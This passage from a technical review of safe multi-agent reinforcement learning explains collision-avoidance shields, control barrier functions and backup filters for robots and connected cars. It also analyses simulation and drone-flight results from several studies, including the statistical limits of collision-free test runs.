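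Gu and colleagues tested both methods on two sets of simulated robot tasks they had built for the purpose. They report that both consistently met the cost limits and earned rewards comparable to those of other methods. In one task, an agent received a cost of 1 whenever the robot came within 1.8 m of a wall or fell over. However, in the demonstration videos in the project's code repository, *Multi Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, the captions for a task with a many-legged robot label MACPO's behaviour safe and MAPPO-Lagrangian's unsafe. One video is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the difference between the two methods.

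A limit on average cost, like a collision penalty, permits collisions even when it is perfectly enforced. Without a discount, if a collision adds 1 to the cost and the limit is 0.001 per trip, a fleet may have one collision in every 1,000 trips. Discounting permits more, because later collisions count for less. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so a policy that crashed at step 500 of every trip would satisfy a limit of 0.01.

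A limit of zero would exclude collisions in theory, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if no collisions occur. But training has to estimate the average, and after 100,000 simulated trips without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this statistical safety with a requirement that holds at every moment of every trip. To meet the stricter requirement, something has to check individual actions.

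### Shields that replace unsafe actions

A shield is a program that receives the actions the policies choose and replaces any unsafe ones before the robots carry them out. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) built shields for groups that learn by MARL. Their example has two robots on a small grid. Each robot can move left, move right or stay, and it earns 10 points at a goal and loses 1 for a collision. The penalty cannot prevent collisions during training, because the robots learn about it only by trying unsafe actions.

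To build the shield, engineers write the safety requirement in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robots are never in the same cell". They also supply a rough model of the surroundings, which in this example contains only the distance between the robots and how each joint action changes it. Software then treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings make a move and the shield responds with a joint action. The shield loses if the robots ever reach an unsafe state. The software solves the game in advance to find the winning region, which is the set of all states from which the shield can keep the robots safe forever.

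During operation, the shield allows a joint action if the next state lies in the winning region. Otherwise it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few robots' choices as possible. If the robots are in neighbouring cells and the right-hand robot tries to move into the other's cell, the shield makes the right-hand robot stay where it is. The shield also deducts a point from that robot's reward, so that its policy learns to stop proposing the move.

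This proves that no collision occurs, during training or afterwards, as long as the rough model and the written requirement cover every way of colliding. It is easy to leave one out. For example, two neighbouring robots that swap places collide without ever being in the same cell, so ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had to prohibit swaps separately.

A central shield needs every robot's position and proposed action, and the work of building it grows exponentially with the number of robots, as does the number of joint actions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also divided the set of possible situations among several smaller shields, which robots join and leave as they move. They tested both designs on six simulated tasks and report that the shields kept the robots safe without making the learned policies worse.

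Each robot can also have its own shield, so that no central computer has to approve joint actions. Each shield must then permit only actions that are safe in combination with everything the other shields permit. At the doorway from the previous section, the only unsafe combination is both robots going. A central shield can allow either robot through, but separate shields that can't communicate need a rule fixed in advance: if the left robot's shield permits "go", the right robot's may permit only "wait". The right robot then waits even when the left one isn't going to move. This rule gives the left robot fixed priority, which is one of the two conventions that a shared reward gave no basis for choosing between.

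### A limit on how fast the margin shrinks

Grid cells suit warehouse robots better than cars or drones, which steer and brake over a continuous range. For these, engineers often use a control barrier function (CBF). Let *h* be the distance between two robots minus the minimum permitted distance, so that the pair is safe when *h* is zero or more. The filter permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

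where α is a positive constant. While *h* is large, the robots may approach each other quickly. As *h* falls, the permitted closing speed falls with it, and at *h* = 0 they may not come any closer.

A short calculation shows that this is enough. The rate of change of h·e^(αt) is e^(αt)·(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at or above zero. The product therefore never falls, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt).

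Robots that start with a positive margin always keep one. More general versions replace α·*h* with any increasing function of *h* that is zero at *h* = 0.

If α = 1 per second and two robots are 1 m farther apart than the minimum distance, the gap may close at up to 1 m/s, or 0.5 m/s for each robot if they share the limit equally. When they are only 0.2 m farther apart than the minimum, the limit is 0.2 m/s for the pair, or 0.1 m/s each.

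The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition. If the policies propose the actions u_policy, the filter finds the actions *u* that

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h for every pair, with *u* within the robots' physical limits.

If the proposed action meets every condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. In many models of robot motion, dh/dt depends linearly on the action, so the filter's calculation is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The filter works with any source of proposals, including hand-written rules, and its proof doesn't depend on how well a policy has learned.

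### Dividing the permission between robots

A central filter can adjust the robots' proposed speeds jointly. Suppose that *h* = 1 m, which limits their combined approach speed to 1 m/s, and that robot 1 proposes 0.9 m/s and robot 2 proposes 0.3 m/s. The total is 0.2 m/s over the limit, and the smallest change takes 0.1 m/s from each, leaving 0.8 and 0.2 m/s. If each robot instead runs its own filter with an equal share of the limit, robot 1 has to slow to 0.5 m/s while robot 2 continues at 0.3 m/s. Their total is then 0.8 m/s, which is 0.2 m/s below the limit.

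The shares do not have to be equal. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) gives more of the permission to the vehicle that is approaching the other, such as the rear car in a queue. Any division is safe if both robots use the same one and the shares add up to no more than the whole. If a software update gives each of two robots 70%, the pair can close too fast even though each robot obeys its own filter.

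The number of conditions grows with the number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Three robots have 3 pairs, twenty have 190 and a hundred have 4,950. This is far slower than the exponential growth of a central shield. Robots can also ignore each other if they are too far apart to meet before both could stop.

More pairs also mean more conditions that a single action must satisfy. This is never a problem for robots that can stop instantly, because standing still makes every dh/dt zero, which satisfies all the conditions at once. Slow indoor robots can stop almost instantly, but cars can't.

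### When no permitted action is left

A car's controls set its acceleration, so even full braking changes the gap only gradually. Two cars that approach head-on at 10 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s² each need 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 m to stop, or 16.7 m together. If the gap is 12 m, they have not touched and the state is still in the safe set. But even if both brake fully from that moment, they collide about 0.8 seconds later, each still moving at 5.3 m/s.

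A barrier condition can let the cars reach this point. Computers check it at intervals, so in practice it often takes the form

h(next step) ≥ (1 − λ)·h(this step),

where λ is the largest fraction of the margin that may disappear in one step. The next table uses λ = 0.2 and a check every 0.1 seconds. For simplicity, *h* is the whole gap between the bumpers.

| Gap | Loss permitted in the next step | Loss without braking | Decision of the filter | Can full braking still prevent a crash? |
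|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 4.0 m | 2.0 m | No change | Yes |
| 18 m | 3.6 m | 2.0 m | No change | Yes |
| 16 m | 3.2 m | 2.0 m | No change | No |
| 12 m | 2.4 m | 2.0 m | No change | No |
| 10 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | No change | No |
| 8 m | 1.6 m | 2.0 m | No permitted action | No |

Even with full braking, the last loss is 1.94 m, more than the 1.6 m permitted. The cars meet the condition at every earlier step, and the filter first reports a problem when the gap is less than half of what they need to stop. *BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) makes the same point about a single robot, which can meet the condition at every step and still reach a state with no permitted action.

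The earlier proof that the margin stays positive is still correct, but it assumes that the robots satisfy the condition at all times, and here they can't. The missing guarantee is recursive feasibility, which means that a filter that finds a safe action now will also find one at every later step.

For two cars on a straight road, a more cautious setting would be enough. In continuous time, the condition limits the closing speed to α·*h*, so at 20 m/s the cars have to start braking when the gap is 20/α metres. To stay within the limit, they must then reduce their closing speed by 20α m/s². Together they can brake at 12 m/s², so α can be at most 0.6 per second. They would begin to brake 33 m apart, twice the distance they need. But in real traffic a car must also avoid the cars behind and beside it and the edge of its lane, and an action that satisfies one condition may break another. According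 to Xu and colleagues, no general method can construct a barrier that always leaves a permitted action when braking and steering have limits. They add that earlier filters for connected cars assumed one would exist. When no action is permitted, some of these filters trigger an emergency stop, which isn't guaranteed to be safe.

### Keeping an escape available

Xu and colleagues' solution is to check at every step that the vehicles could still stop safely. They define a backup manoeuvre in which each vehicle brakes as hard as it can until it stands still, while steering along its route. The filter predicts this manoeuvre for all vehicles and finds the smallest margin that would occur along the way, called the backup value B. It then applies the barrier condition to B:

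B(next step) ≥ (1 − λ)·B(this step).

For the head-on cars at 10 m/s, B is the gap minus 16.7 m. At a gap of 20 m, B is 3.3 m, and with λ = 0.2 it must be at least 2.7 m after the next step. If neither car braked, the gap would shrink to 18 m and B to 1.3 m, so the filter does not allow this. Full braking would keep B at 3.3 m, but braking at about 4 m/s² is enough, and the filter applies that because it is the smallest permitted change. The one-step condition required no braking at this distance.

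Recursive feasibility follows by induction. Suppose B is zero or more. If all vehicles start the backup manoeuvre, they follow the path that the filter predicted, on which no margin is smaller than B. Braking therefore satisfies the condition, so the filter has at least one permitted action. Whichever permitted action the vehicles take, B remains zero or more, so the same argument applies at the next step. The proof covers any number of vehicles, because one joint manoeuvre satisfies the conditions for all pairs and lane edges.

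This filter requires a harder calculation than an ordinary barrier filter, and a solver may return a wrong answer or none. Xu and colleagues therefore use the solver only to suggest an action. The filter checks the suggestion exactly and switches to the backup manoeuvre if no suggestion passes. An older method, model predictive shielding, uses the same kind of check but replaces every rejected action with the backup manoeuvre, so a car can go straight from normal driving to full braking.

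Dividing the permitted loss in h between two cars is also harder in discrete time. In continuous time, dh/dt is a sum of one part for each car, so each car can limit its own part. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, the cars' movements and turns interact, and two cars that each keep to half of the permitted loss can together exceed it. To prevent this, each pair of cars computes the direction that separates their predicted braking positions, and each car limits its own movement along that direction. Each car has to broadcast its state and route once per step, but not its planned action. Xu and colleagues proved that this version is also recursively feasible. They used it with driving policies trained by MAPPO, and in their simulations only filters with a backup manoeuvre avoided every collision.

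### Reachability and learned barriers

A filter that relies on braking along the route rejects some safe states, because a car might also avoid a crash by swerving. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis avoids this by computing all the states from which some sequence of actions prevents a collision. It gives the least restrictive filter possible, but it isn't practical for large groups because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Xu and colleagues describe each car with five variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and steering angle. On a grid with ten values per variable, two cars have 10 billion joint states and three have 10¹⁵.

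Another approach is to train a neural network as the barrier function. Graph control barrier functions, which include the method GCBF+, take the positions of a robot's neighbours as input and can handle a changing number of them. In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained such a network alongside a navigation policy. They trained with only eight agents and report that the policy also worked with thousands. Their method fits the networks to an equation from optimal control rather than rewarding robots for good outcomes by trial and error. They argue that earlier graph barriers account for only the next step, which can bring robots in dense groups too close together and cause deadlock or a collision.

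Learned barriers scale well, but Xu and colleagues note that the large-scale ones remain unverified. To verify one, engineers would have to prove that every state the network labels safe has an action that satisfies the barrier condition. Training checks only a sample of states. If a network were right in 99.9% of the states a robot meets, it would still make about 36 errors an hour at ten checks a second. Most would probably be harmless, but training does not show which. Garg and colleagues list the number of variables, the changing set of neighbours and communication delays as obstacles to verification in groups.

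Chauhan and Garg build the barrier condition into a single robot's policy during training, then run the policy without a filter. The robot reacts faster as a result, but nothing corrects the policy's mistakes.

Garg and colleagues compare the main approaches by whether their assumptions hold in practice. They conclude that shielding, in which they include barrier filters, offers guarantees in theory and in practice, while learned barriers and constrained MARL offer them only in theory. Constrained MARL has the advantage of needing no model of how the robots move.

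### Deadlock and delay

The proofs in this section do not guarantee that robots reach their goals, since two robots that never move would meet the safety condition in every one. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, each with its goal behind the other, and both policies propose driving straight ahead. With α = 1 per second and an initial margin of 1 m, the filter slows them so that after three seconds the margin is 5 cm and each robot may move at no more than 2.5 cm/s. They continue to slow down and never pass. Garg and colleagues call the missing property liveness, meaning that something good eventually happens, such as each robot reaching its goal. Liveness needs a separate argument, for example one based on a priority rule or on a policy that has learned to step aside.

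Simplified shapes can also cause deadlock. Many filters treat each robot as a disk because distances between disks are easy to calculate. The cars in Xu and colleagues' simulations were 4.6 m long and 2.0 m wide, so a disk that covers one has a diameter of 5.0 m. The disks of two cars side by side in lanes 3.5 m apart would overlap, so the filter would not let the cars pass each other. Xu and colleagues avoid this by using the exact rectangles, which makes the calculation more complicated.

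A filter causes further delay if the policy relies on it. During training, many unsafe proposals may lead to the same corrected movement and earn the same reward, so the policy doesn't learn which was better. The robots then keep proposing unsafe actions, and the filter keeps slowing them down. Xu and colleagues subtract reward in proportion to the size of each correction, much as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues penalize the policy when their shield intervenes. Such training can make corrections rarer, but the proof still applies only while the filter is running.

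### What has to be true

Small errors in the model behind a proof can eliminate the whole safety margin. The next table shows how far apart the cars approaching head-on must be when one assumption fails.

| Situation | Gap needed to avoid a crash |
|---|---|
| All assumptions correct: 10 m/s each, both brake at 6 m/s² | 16.7 m |
| Both cars brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road | 25.0 m |
| Both cars are really travelling at 11 m/s | 20.2 m |
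| A late message makes both cars brake 0.2 seconds late | 20.7 m |
| One of the cars does not brake | No gap is enough |

Engineers can allow for some errors in a proof's assumptions by assuming weaker brakes, adding the largest sensor error to the minimum distance, and using the longest expected delay. Each allowance makes the robots slower or keeps them farther apart. It must cover the worst case, because a proof based on typical braking doesn't apply when the road is icy.

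Extra distance can't always make up for limited sensing, because a filter has no condition for a robot it has not detected. A robot's sensors must therefore reach farther than its stopping distance, which may not be possible at a blind corner. Xu and colleagues instead assume that all vehicles share their states and routes through reliable messages without delay.

The model must also match the timing of the real system. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers only the moments when the filter runs, which were 0.1 seconds apart in their simulations. It does not rule out the corners of two cars touching briefly between checks. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in that interval, and the required clearance between cars was 10 cm.

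The vehicles must also begin in a state from which they can still avoid a collision, and any vehicle that joins later must leave the group in such a state. Ahmad and colleagues prove that their learned driving policies are safe if the barrier conditions hold at the start and the controller continues to satisfy them. In their traffic simulations, however, the success rate was at least 95% but below 100%, with crashes and departures from the road counted as failures. In one of their simulators, a vehicle that arrives or crashes stays in place for two seconds as an obstacle. This sudden change from moving car to fixed obstacle violates the motion model, which may explain some of the failures.

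Cooperation is the hardest assumption to replace with a larger safety margin. In the last row of the table, one car can stop, but the other will still drive into it. A filter that divides responsibility between two robots protects them only if both do their part, and a pedestrian, a human driver or another company's robot may not. *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, by Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, studies robots that don't know each other's policies and must estimate them from observed behaviour. The method calculates a lower bound on the probability that an action avoids a dangerous combination of positions, and permits the action only if that bound is high enough. If no action qualifies, the robot takes the least risky one. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the other robots behaving roughly as the method assumes.

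## Simulation tests of collision-avoidance methods

The example of the head-on cars in the previous section showed that, in theory, a filter can meet its condition at every step and still leave vehicles with no safe action. Simulations can measure how often this happens in traffic, how much a filter delays the vehicles, and how a policy behaves without the filter it trained with. Two studies from 2026 examine much of this using policies trained by MARL. One favours a filter that runs on every vehicle at all times, and the other favours a policy that has learned to operate without one.

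### Learned drivers at two junctions

Xu and colleagues tested their backup filter on maps of two real junctions in Aachen, Germany: a roundabout with 16 simulated cars and an intersection without traffic lights with 12. The filter permits an action only if all the cars could still brake to a stop along their routes without a collision. Each car drove a random route at up to 50 km/h and began a new one when it reached its exit. They trained each policy with MAPPO at one junction, then tested it on that map and on the other, unseen one.

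In four stages, Xu and colleagues trained policies with different safety rewards, added filters to some badly trained policies, trained those policies further with a filter on, and compared the result with recorded human drivers. They counted contact with the edge of the lane as a collision and counted a crash between two cars twice.

In the first stage, Xu and colleagues trained ten policies with each of three safety rewards, without a filter, and kept everything else the same. The first reward, a common rule of thumb, deducts points when two cars would soon collide at their present speeds or when a car nears the edge of its lane. The second deducts points when an action breaks the one-step barrier condition. The third deducts points when an action breaks the backup condition, so a car loses points as soon as it is no longer guaranteed to stop in time, which may be long before any contact.

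| Safety reward in training | Collisions per km, own map | Collisions per km, unseen map | Cars reaching their exit per second, own map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| One-step barrier condition | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| Backup condition | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.05 |

The backup reward greatly reduced collisions and barely affected traffic flow. Even so, there was still one collision for every 20 km driven (0.05 per km), and one for every 1.7 km on the unseen map. Xu and colleagues conclude that learning alone is not enough to keep vehicles safe on new maps. That is fair for these policies, but each was trained on a single junction. Policies trained on hundreds of junctions might do better on a new one.

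### Filters around bad drivers

For the second stage, Xu and colleagues wanted policies that would make a filter intervene often. They took the ten time-to-collision policies from an early point in training, when the cars drove fast and crashed often. They tested each filter with every policy on both maps, with three runs per map of one simulated minute each, for a total of 60 runs per filter.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the backup guarantee lapsed | Switches to emergency braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Cars reaching their exit per second | Computing time per step |
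|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 | – |
| One-step filters (five designs) | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.75 to 1.12 | 5 to 16 ms |
| Older backup filter with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 | 15.5 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 | 12.3 ms |
| New backup filter, one central computer | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 | 80.6 ms |
| New backup filter, one per car | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 12.6 ms |

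Consistent with the theory, every collision under a one-step filter followed a moment when no permitted action was left. One of the five one-step filters used the exact shapes of the cars and still had 0.61 collisions per km, while a backup filter with rounded, approximate shapes had none. The failures therefore came from looking only one step ahead.

The backup filters also helped over a third more cars reach their exits, because cars that crashed had to start again. Model predictive shielding avoided collisions just as well as the new filter, but switched cars to full braking about 20 times as often. Similar numbers of cars reached their exits with both methods, so the extra braking would matter mainly to passengers.

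A filter is usable only if it finishes computing within the 0.1 seconds between two decisions. On the roundabout, the central version took longer than that with 20 or more cars. With one filter per car, the average computing time rose only from 3.3 ms for 2 cars to 8.0 ms for 50. Cars in dense traffic drive more slowly and travel less far before they stop, so each has to consider only a limited number of neighbours.

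The simulator moved the cars using the same equations and 0.1-second steps that the filter used to predict their motion, and every message arrived on time. Wet roads and late messages therefore could not cause prediction errors. Under these conditions, the new filter is already proven to prevent collisions, so its result of zero collisions mainly confirms that the software does what the theorem requires. The other columns are more informative because no proof determines how often a filter brakes or how many cars get through.

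### Training with the filter switched on

A policy that crashes on a new road needs more training there, but training on a real road has to avoid crashes. In the third stage, Xu and colleagues trained the ten bad policies further on each map, using a filter that corrected their actions and a reward that penalized each correction. No car collided during this training when the backup filter was on, compared with 2.29 collisions per km with no filter and the original reward.

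They then removed the filter to see what the policies had learned. The policies' own collision rate had fallen from 0.89 per km to 0.04. (The starting figure is lower than the 1.39 in the table, possibly because these runs lasted eight minutes instead of one, or for some other reason that Xu and colleagues do not discuss.) The same amount of extra training without a filter only reduced the rate to 0.59. The number of cars reaching their exits rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the policies had not reduced collisions by keeping the cars still. When the filter was turned back on, it changed 6.1% of the policies' actions, compared with 13.7% before.

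### The comparison with recorded drivers

The fourth stage used camera-drone recordings of the same roundabout. Xu and colleagues selected 112 periods when only cars and vans were on the road. In these periods, 1,264 vehicles drove a total of 115 km. They replaced each vehicle with a simulated car or van that entered at the recorded time, position and speed and took the same route. The further-trained policies controlled all the simulated vehicles, with the filter on.

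| | Recorded people | Filtered policies |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Typical jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

No simulated vehicle collided or touched the edge of its lane. About 90% of the time saved came before the cars joined the ring, where the policies accepted much smaller gaps than people did. People entered ahead of a circulating car about half the time when it was 3.9 seconds away, compared with 1.4 seconds for the policies.

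The filter has no right-of-way rule and permits any entry after which all the vehicles could still stop. In one example, a car enters just ahead of another, which has to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s. In the recording, the person driving the entering car waited 5.4 seconds for the second car and two more to pass. The simulated cars can use such gaps because each one has access to its neighbours' speeds and routes and relies on those neighbours to brake. A person at the entry does not know whether a circulating car is about to leave the ring.

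The simulated traffic included none of the recorded people, so they could not react to the policies. The 14% saving is therefore the difference between a roundabout used only by people and one used only by cooperating, connected cars. A driver in the ring who has right of way might not brake for a car that cuts in 1.4 seconds ahead, and the proof does not cover vehicles that fail to brake. Xu and colleagues leave mixed traffic, pedestrians and cyclists to future work.

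### What a policy fails to learn behind a filter

The penalty for corrections addresses a problem from the previous section, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If a filter limits a robot to 0.5 m/s as it approaches a shelf, the robot moves at 0.5 m/s and earns the same reward whether the policy proposes 0.6, 1 or 2 m/s. A critic that learns from the proposals will then rate 2 m/s beside a shelf as a good action, since it has never led to a crash. Nothing in the training data favors a lower proposal, so a small error in the critic can lead the policy to propose higher speeds.

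Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways to connect a filter to a single learning agent. Engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the critic has to learn its effects from experience. They can also treat it as the last layer of the policy and calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the corrected action. In the example, the calculated change is exactly zero for any proposal above 0.5 m/s, so the training signal in that direction disappears.

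In theory, both arrangements can achieve the same maximum return under mild assumptions. In the experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with a suitable penalty, that arrangement matched or beat the other on a range of tasks.

As long as the filter stays on, aliasing mainly reduces performance. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) examined what happens when the filter is removed. Their simulated robots are disks with a radius of 15 cm in a 10 by 10 m arena with two or four round obstacles. Each robot starts on a circle and has to reach the opposite side, so all their paths cross in the middle, where the obstacles are. During training, a central barrier filter corrected every unsafe action, and the training data contained no collisions.

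One of the learners tested was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method whose critic rates the policy's proposed actions before the filter changes them. With three robots and four obstacles, the SAC policies collided in 98.3% of test episodes after the filter was removed, though nearly every robot still reached its goal. The filter alone had prevented collisions during training, and the policies had learned to rely on it.

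### Copying the filter into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, they replaced SAC with implicit Q-learning, which learns values only for actions the robots carried out. The policy then learns to imitate those actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. Beside the shelf, the data now include a speed of 0.5 m/s but never 2 m/s. This change alone cut the share of episodes with a collision from 98.3% to 8.0%.

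The remaining collisions occur because a filter keeps robots away from near-collisions, so the policy has no examples of how to get out of one. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore generated such situations with software that places each robot within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or another robot, heading towards it. The software then uses the training filter to compute a safe action. The policy learns to copy these actions, a step called distillation, without any robot having to move. The finished policy uses only what a robot can detect within 2.5 or 3 m, and the robots exchange no messages.

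Trained with three robots and then tested without a filter, the variants performed as follows:

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots | Robots reaching their goal, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
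| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

Distillation did most of the work. In the crowd of 16, pure copying without any reward was the safest method, but fewer robots arrived.

### How far copying errors can go

A copied filter is never perfect, so Gadipudi and colleagues worked out how much damage an error can do. Let *h* again be the distance to an obstacle minus the required minimum. The minimum includes a safety margin ρ, so a robot touches the obstacle only if *h* falls below −ρ. Let ν be the amount by which the robot approaches faster than the barrier condition permits. For robots that can change speed instantly,

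h(next step) ≥ (1 − α·Δt)·h(this step) − Δt·ν,

where Δt is the length of a step. Suppose ν never exceeds some value ν_max. At h = −ν_max/α, the first term moves *h* back up by Δt·ν_max and the second takes away the same amount, so *h* cannot fall any further.

In these experiments, α was 3 per second and the margin around obstacles was 7.5 cm. Small errors do not add up over time, so a robot that is always 0.15 m/s too fast can enter the margin by at most 5 cm, however long it drives. To hit an obstacle, it has to be at least 0.225 m/s too fast at some point. The margin between two robots was 20 cm, and the corresponding limit is 0.6 m/s.

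However, training reduces the average error and does not set a maximum. For the average, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that the probability of a collision with a given obstacle at any one step is at most

C · (average of ν²) / (αρ)²,

where C allows for larger errors in the states the robots really meet than in the invented ones. This bound is very loose. One policy for five robots had a typical (root mean square) ν of 0.05 m/s. If that figure holds for obstacles and C is 1, the bound is about 5% per step, and over a single second of 20 steps it adds up to about 100%. The policy actually collided in 0.7% of episodes. The theory is more useful as a guide to training: across 21 policies, those that copied the filter more accurately also tended to collide less, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

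The corresponding bound for robots that control their acceleration, as real ones do, has an extra term for the time between steps. In the worst simulated approach, this effect used up 8 to 10 cm of a 10 cm margin. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore rely on tests for such robots, including the drones they flew.

### From three robots to twenty, and into the air

With local sensing and no filter, the distilled policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. In the hardest scenes, with three robots and four obstacles, 93 to 95% of the robots reached their goals. Even with the filter itself, only 95% did. For comparison, Gadipudi and colleagues trained policies with CBF-RL, a 2025 method that uses the reward to discourage unsafe proposed actions. With local sensing and three robots, the CBF-RL policies had collisions in 5 to 44% of episodes, and most of the robots did not reach their goals in the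 scenes with four obstacles.

Giving the distilled policies the position of every robot and obstacle, instead of only local sensing, made them less safe. Robots with this information collided in 49 of 1,800 episodes, nearly all in the hardest scenes. They went through narrow gaps between obstacles where robots with local sensing waited.

Gadipudi and colleagues then ran policies trained with three robots on larger teams without further training. No episode with up to eight robots had a collision. When the robots had random starts and goals, collisions occurred in fewer than 1% of episodes with up to 16 robots and in 3.3% of episodes with 20. That is a good result for a policy trained with only two neighbours, but a collision in one of every 30 episodes would be far too many for a warehouse.

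The same kind of policy also controlled small Crazyflie quadrotors flying at a fixed height among stacks of buckets. Cameras on the laboratory walls tracked the drones, and a laptop calculated what each drone could detect and ran its policy. The drones moved at most about 0.4 m/s along either axis of the arena. In 17 of 18 flights, all drones reached their goals without contact. Of these 17 flights, 15 involved three drones and two involved five. Three of the 17 used obstacles that existed only in the software.

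In the remaining flight, the obstacles stood in a tight row. Two drones met in the middle gap, and the policy steered them towards each other until they touched. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the contact to the policy because the drones had followed its commands accurately.

### What a clean record proves

If each episode has a probability *p* of a collision and the episodes are independent, the probability of *n* collision-free episodes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 1,800, this falls to 5% when *p* is 0.17%. A run of 1,800 collision-free episodes therefore rules out collision rates above 0.17% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million collision-free episodes.

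The same calculation for other results gives these ranges:

| What was counted | Failures | Rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated episodes with distilled policies and local sensing | 0 of 1,800 | Up to 0.17% |
| The same, without the episodes that had only one robot | 0 of 1,200 | Up to 0.25% |
| Separately trained policies with any collision in 100 episodes | 0 of 18 | Up to 15% |
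| Drone flights | 1 of 18 | 0.14% to 27% |
| One-minute runs with the new backup filter, one per car | 0 of 60 | Up to 5% |

The third row matters because the 1,800 episodes were not fully independent. They came from 18 policies with 100 episodes each, and a flaw in one policy would recur across its episodes. There are therefore only 18 trials for estimating how often the method produces a bad policy, which is what someone using it to train a new policy would want to know.

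The range for the flights is too wide to show much more than that success is more common than failure. The average also obscures differences between layouts, such as the tight row, where the only flight failed.

The distance driven is also too short to show that a car is safe. It is unclear whether each of the ten policies that Xu and colleagues compared with people drove the whole 115 km. Even if they did, 1,150 km without a collision would be compatible with a rate of about one collision every 380 km. The case for the filter therefore rests on the proof and its assumptions.

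These limits apply only to situations like those in the test. Gadipudi and colleagues varied the weight that training gives to copying the filter. Three-robot teams had no collisions in 300 episodes at the lowest weight and none in 300 at the highest. Teams of 16 robots had collisions in 36% of episodes at the lowest weight and in 1.3% at the highest. More episodes with three robots would probably not have revealed this difference.

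A collision count can also miss lapses that did no harm. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the older backup filter and the new one each had no collisions in 60 runs. But in 14 of its runs, the older filter let the cars enter states from which the planned emergency braking would have broken a required clearance by up to 1.2 m. Engineers can learn more from a simulation if they also record such margins.

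### Keeping the filter or building safety into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues want to remove the filter mainly because of the computation and communication it requires. For 20 robots, their central filter took 16.9 ms per step, a third of the time available, and it first had to collect every robot's state and proposed action. The distilled policy took 0.6 ms per robot regardless of team size. This is a good argument against central filters but a weaker one against filters in general, because the version by Xu and colleagues, with one filter per car, stayed fast with 50 cars. That version still needs a reliable broadcast from every vehicle at every step, which may not be available where radio contact is poor. The distilled policy has a lasting advantage over both kinds of filter because it needs no messages.

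The argument for keeping the backup filter is that its guarantee does not depend on what the policy has learned. The best policies that Xu and colleagues trained by reward alone still collided on their training map, and collided about twelve times as often on a new one. With the filter, even bad policies had no collisions on either map.

In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) trained small simulated cars at a four-way intersection, comparing a reward based on the one-step barrier condition with rewards based on time to collision and on distance. They ran the policies without a safety filter and scored them by arrivals minus collisions, with a deduction for rough driving. Averaged over all settings, the barrier reward scored 7.2, the time-to-collision reward −2.3 and the distance reward −2.8. With the best setting for each, the scores were 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5, so the barrier reward's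 advantage came largely from being easier to tune.

The combined score does not show how many collisions occurred. When Xu and colleagues counted collisions separately at the two junctions in Aachen, a one-step barrier reward led to slightly fewer collisions than the time-to-collision reward on the map used for training, but more on the unseen map.

Ahmad and colleagues instead made the barrier conditions a permanent part of each vehicle's controller. A learned policy chooses a driving skill, and a small optimisation problem turns it into steering and acceleration under those conditions. Training adjusts the settings of that problem, including how strictly the conditions limit the vehicle. The vehicles always need this computation because they have no unfiltered policy to fall back on. Some of the simulated vehicles still failed to arrive safely.

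The evidence favours both training policies to be safer and filtering their actions, where communication allows it. Training with the filter on and a penalty for corrections gave Xu and colleagues policies that rarely needed the filter, which then prevented the remaining collisions, about one for every 25 km. A distilled policy would also be better than an SAC policy if the filter failed. In the flight that ended in contact, a filter would probably have kept the drones apart, since the cameras were tracking both of them. But neither study tested the other's method. Measuring how much safety the filter still adds, and how much time it takes, would require a trial of distilled policies with and without a filter on each robot, in the same crowded scenes.

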